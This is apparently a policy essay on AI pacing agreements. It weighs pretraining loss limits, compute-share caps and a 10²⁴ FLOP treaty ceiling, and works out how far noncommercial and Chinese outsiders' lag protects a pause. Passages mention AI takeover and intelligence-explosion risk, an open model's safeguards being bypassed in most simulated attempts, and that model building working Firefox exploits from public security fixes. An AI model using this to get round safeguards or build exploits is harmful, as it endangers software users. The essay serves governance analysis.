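Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. As Kaplan describes the idea, each lab could adopt the limits individually. The limits would bind only developers that committed to them, and a noncommercial builder could commit without changing anything it does today. Its commitment would still have some value, because it would be promising in advance to stop at the same point as the leaders.

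Marin already works in a way that suits this kind of limit. Its team publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 for the 129-billion-weight model, then finished it in May 2026 with a slightly better result (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). But that loss can't be compared with GPT-3.5's 0.99, because the two teams used different test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily make a shared test set. If a builder publishes its base model, anyone with that test set can measure the loss without the builder's cooperation, but by then it is too late to withdraw the weights.

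### Objections to a loss limit

A loss limit would miss much of the progress that matters. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If OpenAI had accepted a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023, it might still have been able to build GPT-5.2, because most of its progress in those years came from post-training.

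Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes two problems that Anthropic raised:

- companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own;
- they could spend the time under the limit finding better ways to train models.

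Kaplan mainly wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, and a company might reach that point through post-training alone. Larsen and colleagues think this is plausible with the base models companies already have. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, which complained a few days before Kaplan's reply that the company had not named a specific alternative. Anthropic has also proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute, along with other measurements.

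Whether a proposal limits pretraining loss or capability matters for developers who adapt other developers' models. Ai2 built Tülu 3 405B by post-training a base model from Meta, so a limit on pretraining loss would have restricted Meta but not Ai2's post-training, while a limit on capability would have covered both.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that someone could leak or steal methods that companies discover but can't use, which would speed up developers outside the agreement. Such methods could be worth more than new chips to a builder like the Swiss universities, which gets much less from its compute than Alibaba does. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown by US companies to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. Both effects are possible under a loss limit, since leading models would improve more slowly while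 unpublished research continued. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit that research too, but they support the loss limit even without this.

A company could also cheat by artificially raising a capable model's perplexity. In Larsen and colleagues' deliberately silly example, a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. They expect auditors to notice tricks this obvious but worry about subtler ones. They also note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge compliance.

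### A cap on the share of compute

A few days before Pachocki's proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggested controlling what companies do with their chips:

1. A company logs all its computing work.
2. It sorts the work into categories, such as serving customers, safety research and improving capabilities.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks.
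4. An independent auditor checks them.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all limits on the inputs to AI research need records like these, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

The companies would then move compute away from capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% in serving customers. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by about a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They consider a year too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up a more lasting arrangement.

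The same cap would do far more damage to a noncommercial builder. A company can shift chips to serving its paying customers, but Marin has few or no customers, and training a better model counts as capabilities work. With 15% of its 768 chips, Marin would have had about 115 for its latest run, which would have taken 533 days instead of 80. The rest would have sat idle or been used for something other than building models.

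Dean and Larsen include an appendix on how to limit the scheme to frontier companies. Such a limit makes sense because a cap on a share of compute restricts a small laboratory as severely as a large company, but capping the small laboratory achieves far less. They also suggest that companies first publish the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. That law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about fifteen times as much as Apertus used.

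An exempt nonprofit could still become a loophole. Dean and Larsen worry that companies might use outside compute that their disclosures don't cover, and want companies to state explicitly that they aren't doing so. A company under the cap could pay a university to run experiments and then read the published results. An auditor might struggle to distinguish this from the funding that Nvidia, Google and other companies already give to open research for ordinary reasons. Counting a signatory's research grants towards its own cap would help, but it could also cut off money that noncommercial builders depend on.

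### A treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP

One lasting arrangement that Dean and Larsen suggest is an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under monitoring. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for.

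These limits apply whether or not a developer is near the frontier. The table compares them with the noncommercial runs that have a compute figure or estimate.

| Noncommercial run | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 |
| K2-V2 | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 2.25 |
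| Japan's 172-billion-weight model | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B, if trained on 6 trillion tokens | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.39 |
| Marin's Snowball | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.12 |
| Largest Olmicro model | 8.5 × 10²² | 0.085 |
| Open Athena's DNA model | about 10²¹ | 0.001 |

The ceiling would prohibit repeating any of the large noncommercial runs in this table since Falcon 180B, unless the treaty exempted scientific models such as Evo 2. BLOOM, Snowball and Olmicro would fall in the monitored range, and only Open Athena's DNA model would be small enough to avoid the rules. Builders that start from a company's weights would also face restrictions. If inspectors counted Intern-S1's extra training as post-training, it would be more than eight times the post-training limit.

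It may seem odd to ban a run like Apertus's, which produced a model more than a year behind the frontier. But the same amount of compute produces better models every year. If methods improve sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a current 10²⁶ run after

ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

MIRI's draft treaty therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Open developers could lose more from this ban than from the compute ceiling. Marin, for example, published a new recipe that trained a model with 6.7 times less compute than its old recipe would have needed. Under a fixed ceiling, publishing such a recipe lets everyone build a more capable model without breaking the limit.

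Such a low ceiling would also be politically difficult. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Governments would have to tell universities to stop work that current law does not treat as frontier development.

### What outsiders would have to do

These proposals mainly aim to ease a race among leaders, keep a dangerous capability from existing or spreading, or buy a fixed period of time. Several have more than one of these aims.

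| Proposal | Main purpose | Effect on a noncommercial language-model builder at its present level |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | easing the race and buying a year or two | none, unless governments extend them |
| Tests before release, open or closed | keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading | none while its models are weak enough to be exempt |
| Pachocki's common limits | holding the frontier until monitoring improves | none, even if it signs |
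| Dean and Larsen's compute cap | buying about a year | none if the cap covers only frontier companies, severe otherwise |
| MIRI's draft treaty | keeping superintelligence from existing | a ban on its largest runs and possibly on some of its research |

**Easing a race.** *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) says that no lab can safely slow down alone. A company will accept a limit if it trusts that its rivals won't use the time to overtake it. Developers outside the agreement then need only stay far enough behind that no signatory fears them. A nonprofit more than a year behind meets that condition without promising anything, but Moonshot, about three months behind, may not. Signatories would still want to monitor noncommercial developers and have the right to reconsider the limit if one came close.

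Keeping a capability from existing or spreading requires every developer that could eventually reach it to stop short of it, including those that would take years. A developer that is far behind has more time to join the agreement, but it still has to join. MIRI's draft therefore has to cover universities and state institutes.

Preventing the spread of a capability is less demanding, since a developer may build the model as long as it keeps the weights secure and controls who uses it. But most noncommercial developers build models to publish them. Ai2 or Marin would have to test each model before release and withhold it if it crossed the threshold, and a fully open developer might have to withhold the training recipe as well. A company that sells access to a closed model could keep doing so under the same rule.

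As long as companies remain free to publish open models, noncommercial builders add little to the spread of capabilities. If Moonshot publishes a capability three months after the frontier reaches it, Ai2 changes little by publishing the same capability two years later. But an agreement that aims to stop the spread would have to bind those companies first. Noncommercial builders would then be the next source of open weights, and they would matter most to the agreement at that stage.

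If a proposal slows AI for a fixed period, an outsider has to stay below the limit only until that period ends. Negotiators can compare the year that Dean and Larsen hope to gain, or the one or two years that Amodei mentions, with the lag of the closest outsider. Pachocki's limits would instead last until developers reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. If that took five years instead of one, an outsider that was safely behind at the start could reach the limit while the leaders were still waiting.

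## How long a lag protects an agreement

A lag protects a pause only until the nearest developer outside the agreement catches up. Company-built open models are about four months behind the frontier, so they would undermine a one-year pause long before a university model came close. Noncommercial builders would be the first to undermine a pause only if the companies ahead of them joined it and it lasted about two years. If a capability is dangerous whenever it becomes public, a lag only delays the danger, though defenders can use the time.

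### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose the leading companies stop improving their models for P months. An outsider with a lag of L months starts the pause with a model as good as the frontier was L months earlier. If it keeps improving as fast as the frontier did before the pause, it catches up after L months. The lag therefore protects the pause if P is shorter than L. If P is longer, the outsider spends the last P − L months level with the leaders or ahead of them.

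An outsider whose lag was growing before the pause was moving more slowly than the frontier. If s is its speed as a fraction of the frontier's earlier speed, it arrives after

L / s months.

For example, the estimated growth in effective compute was 1.9 a year for Apertus and 3.3 for the frontier, so s, the ratio of the two, is about 0.58. At that speed, a builder 20 months behind would need about 35 months to reach the frontier's current level. A builder that has stopped training larger or better models would never reach it.

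Leaders would probably stop at the level of their best internal model, which may be months ahead of anything the public can test. An outsider would then need longer than the published lags to match it.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead while its companies slow down. If the leaders slow down instead of stopping completely, an outsider takes longer to catch up, but the leaders' total delay doesn't increase.

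If the leaders slow to half speed and an outsider four months behind continues at full speed, the outsider gains half a month on them every month and catches up after eight months. By then the leaders have made four months of progress instead of eight, so the agreement has delayed them by four months. A complete stop would also delay them by four months, but the outsider would catch up after four months instead of eight.

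So if an outsider continues at full speed, the leaders can delay themselves by a total of L months before they lose their lead, however they spread the delay. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for is four to eight times the 93-day lag that Raschka found for the best open-weight model in December 2026. US companies could delay that long and keep their lead only if the nearest outsiders joined them or slowed down too.

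### Why an outsider may slow down

Followers learn from leaders, so they may slow down when the leaders do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people planning a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if US companies slowed. They distinguish Chinese companies' homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, from capabilities derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and distillation.

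A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let h be the homegrown share of an outsider's speed, and suppose the rest rises and falls with the leaders' speed. If the leaders continue at a fraction r of their earlier speed, the outsider's speed is

s = h + (1 − h) × r.

Each month it gains s − r = h × (1 − r) months on the leaders, while the agreement delays the leaders by 1 − r months. When the outsider draws level, the total delay is therefore

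L / h,

whatever the value of r. With a four-month lag, the leaders get four months of delay if the outsider's progress is entirely homegrown, eight if half of it is, and twelve if a third of it is. For two years of delay, the homegrown share could be no more than a sixth.

Nobody has a good estimate of h, but it is clearly below 1. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs to train domestic rivals (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). According to *America First*, a newsletter essay about the open model Kimi K3, it is very plausible that pacing US companies would also slow open models elsewhere, but US labs now rely on several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered. This suggests that h is well above a sixth, though the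 essay includes no estimate.

Chinese companies may already be slowing down for other reasons. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could increase their lag to nine months. They have little spare compute to make up for this. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

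The model is probably too favourable to the leaders, because a follower can keep catching up after the leaders stop. During a pause, the companies would presumably keep selling their existing models, and outsiders could keep training on the outputs. Anthropic believes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the US frontier, but not level with it or past it. If that is right, having no newer models to learn from would make it harder for an outsider to overtake the leaders, but would do less to stop it from catching up. The leaders could also slow outsiders' progress by pausing at a model they had never released.

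Noncommercial builders depend more on open weights and published research, much of which comes from Chinese companies, than on the leaders' outputs. A pause among US companies would leave that supply intact. If the Chinese companies joined the pause and published less, Ai2, Marin and the Swiss universities would probably slow down as well.

### Why an outsider may speed up

A pause could also send people and money to whoever is still building large models. Ai2's chief executive left in 2026 because he wanted to do research at the largest scale, which then meant working for a company. If companies agreed to stop their largest runs, researchers with the same ambition might leave for noncommercial labs. Investors and customers could follow them, and cloud providers would have chips to rent that the signatories no longer needed for training.

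State backing could make the largest difference. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and its experiments would cost roughly a billion dollars, which Abu Dhabi could pay. Its government might find the expense easier to justify if a pause at the frontier let it catch up. No such pause has happened yet, so we can only guess how many people and how much money would move.

Outsiders would also progress faster if the agreement made methods public. The LessWrong thread started by backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal under which developers would share every advance in training methods. Sharing was supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit the advances. backslashN worries that this no longer holds, since most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Another commenter concludes that secret projects are easier than assumed in Plan A,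 so the pause "cannot last as long". Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which could still be more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

If methods kept improving sixfold a year and everyone could use them, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take

10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

two years later. That is only slightly more than Marin used for its 535-billion-weight model, so a nonprofit could reach today's frontier in about two years without buying any more chips. Methods would probably improve more slowly if the leaders gave up capabilities research altogether. If they gave up only their largest training runs and published the rest of their work, sixfold a year would be more plausible.

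### How the nearest outsider sets the limit

When there are several outsiders, the one with the smallest L / s determines how long a pause can last. The others make no difference to that date. An example with two outsiders makes this easier to see. It assumes that

- the leading companies all stop on the same day and keep their word;
- one company that publishes its weights is 4 months behind, the average that Epoch AI measured for the best open models in early 2026;
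- one noncommercial builder is 20 months behind, at the long end of the estimate for Marin's new model;
- both outsiders move at the frontier's earlier speed and publish a model as soon as it reaches the frozen level;
- if the company joins, it doesn't build or publish a model at that level during the pause.

| Length of pause | Company outside the agreement | Company inside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
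| 3 months | Nobody reaches the frozen level. The company is 1 month short. | Nobody reaches it. The noncommercial builder is 17 months short. |
| 12 months | The company reaches it after 4 months. The noncommercial builder is 8 months short. | Nobody reaches it. The noncommercial builder is 8 months short. |
| 24 months | The company reaches it after 4 months and the noncommercial builder after 20. | The noncommercial builder reaches it after 20 months. |

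The noncommercial builder decides the outcome in only one of the six cases, the 24-month pause that includes the company. It also reaches the frozen level in the 24-month pause that excludes the company, but by then anyone has been able to download an equally good model for 16 months. In the other four cases, it is still at least eight months short when the pause ends.

The company's part of the result is fairly robust. With a four-month lag, it would arrive after 8 months even at half speed. With the nine-month lag that Ahmed mentions, it would arrive after 9 months at full speed. In either case it would break a 12-month pause. It would miss the 12-month deadline only if it lost more than two thirds of its speed with the four-month lag, or more than a quarter with the nine-month lag.

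The noncommercial builder's part is more fragile, because it would have to move at at least 83% of the frontier's earlier speed to cover 20 months of progress in 24. Marin's pretraining lag has been growing by two and a half to four months a year, which means it moves at about 67–79% of the frontier's speed and would need 25 to 30 months. Apertus would need about 35, even if it were only 20 months behind. At their recent speeds, both would miss a two-year deadline, though Marin might miss it by only a month.

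A builder that starts from a company's weights could reach the frontier much sooner. The weights that the company has already published would remain available after it signs the agreement, and they are only four months behind. A state institute that downloaded them would have to add four months of progress, which it could do within a 12-month pause by working at a third of the frontier's earlier speed. Ai2 may have gained about four months with Tülu 3, though companies now leave less for others to add. The table's reassuring result for a 12-month pause depends on the noncommercial builder training from scratch.

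In reality there are also more than two outsiders. If Moonshot AI joined an agreement and Amazon didn't, the lag protecting the agreement would grow from 93 days to 177 at most, by Raschka's figures. The noncommercial builders would determine how long the agreement is protected only after Amazon and every other company ahead of them had joined. Until then, leaving out Ai2 or Marin would make little difference, because a company outside the agreement would catch up first.

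### Dangers with a fixed threshold

A lag can protect a pause that ends before outsiders catch up, but it cannot protect an agreement meant to keep a capability out of circulation permanently, because any outsider that keeps making progress will eventually reach the threshold. A longer lag only delays this. Publication is also irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button" and that one company can publish a model of a kind that another has judged too dangerous to release.

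A model can be useful to attackers even when better ones exist. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes the code of a security fix before the corrected version reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public at the time.

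Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after Epoch had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. The researchers make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. But the experiment shows that a model several months behind the frontier can already do this kind of damage, and Firefox users are not made safer by the fact that Anthropic has a stronger model that attackers can't download.

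GLM-5.3's own safeguards would have done little to prevent misuse. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got around them in 64–100% of attempts, while the same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. A developer outside an agreement can therefore delay a release voluntarily, but two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months.

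Once weights are public, the cost of using them falls. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The true delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. GLM-5.3 Flash is much larger than those models. Its 320 billion weights need about 160 gigabytes of memory at half a byte each, five times as much as the gaming chip has. The blog post *a year to fix security* nevertheless argues that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night.

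If these delays still hold, a frontier capability becomes free to download in a company's open model after about four months, and a home computer can run something comparable within about a year. A noncommercial language model that reaches the same level after 20 months would add little to what people can already download. The lag can be shorter in biology, where Biohub's protein model was at most about three and a half months behind the leading company system on antibodies. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a field like that, a nonprofit could be the first to release an open model that has it.

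### Time for defenders to prepare

Delaying a danger can still help if people use the time to protect themselves. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have the same abilities. For hacking, AISI measured this gap at 4 to 7 months. On this view, an outsider can cross a threshold without doing much harm if defenders have finished preparing by then.

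Defenders used the time before GLM-5.3 to find and fix vulnerabilities. Organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and the developers' better techniques for directing them.

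Yet GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox five months later. Mozilla's work in April surely removed many flaws that attackers could have used, but new code brings new flaws, and attackers can use published fixes to find them. Epoch's researchers reported an unpublished flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October. The researchers also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, while GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours to build.

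Experts quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect AI to favour attackers for the first two to three years but defenders in the long run, when it can find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them and write secure code from the start. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes one possible later stage, the "self-healing network", in which organisations use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor.

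If defenders need two to three years, a lag of 4 to 7 months covers at most about 30% of that time, while a lag of 20 months covers between 56% and 83%. An agreement that kept companies from publishing dangerous models would therefore help defenders a great deal, even if noncommercial builders did not join and reached the same level later. If those builders also moved more slowly than the frontier had, and took 35 months to reach that level, defenders would have nearly all the time the experts think they need.

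People disagree about how quickly defenders can adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend against a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Each is probably right about some defenders. A browser maker with skilled engineers and weekly updates can make good use of a few months, but a hospital with old equipment may not benefit for years.

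Defenders also need a capable model to prepare with. Mozilla could find so many bugs because Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview and given defenders access to it. If a pause had stopped the leaders just short of that capability, an outsider might have built such a model first, and defenders would have had no head start. A pause can therefore take away some of the preparation time that a lag normally provides. Signatories could avoid this by building such models for defensive use without selling them, but they would need an exception to the limit on how far they advance the frontier.

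### Outsiders as an excuse to leave

An outsider could damage an agreement without catching up. A company that regrets signing may claim that others are gaining on it and that it can't keep waiting. The claim only has to be plausible enough for the public or a government to accept it. So even a nonprofit that is 20 months behind and poses no competitive threat could give that company an excuse to leave.

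People who cite outsiders as a reason not to stop have so far pointed to China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's case for export controls also concerns what Chinese developers could do with US chips, and tilmanr and Schaeffer ask whether adversaries could catch up during a slowdown. No leading company seems to have named Ai2, Marin or Apertus as a reason to reject or leave an agreement. This is weak evidence about the future, because no binding pacing agreement exists yet, so no signatory has had to justify leaving one.

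State institutes are easier to use in this way than nonprofits. IFM in Abu Dhabi and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both belong to states that Amodei's argument could cover, and both have trained large models. IFM's K2 Horizon has no score comparing it with the frontier, so nobody could quickly disprove a signatory's claim that IFM was only six months behind.

Negotiators could make the excuse harder to use by writing the condition for leaving into the agreement. For example, a signatory could withdraw only after an independent tester found an outsider within six months of the frozen level. The tester would need to score noncommercial models regularly, which would cost very little compared with training them. Under this rule, a company could not cite a nonprofit 20 months behind as grounds for leaving, but it could cite Moonshot immediately. The negotiators would therefore have to bring Moonshot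 in first or accept a pause of only a few months.
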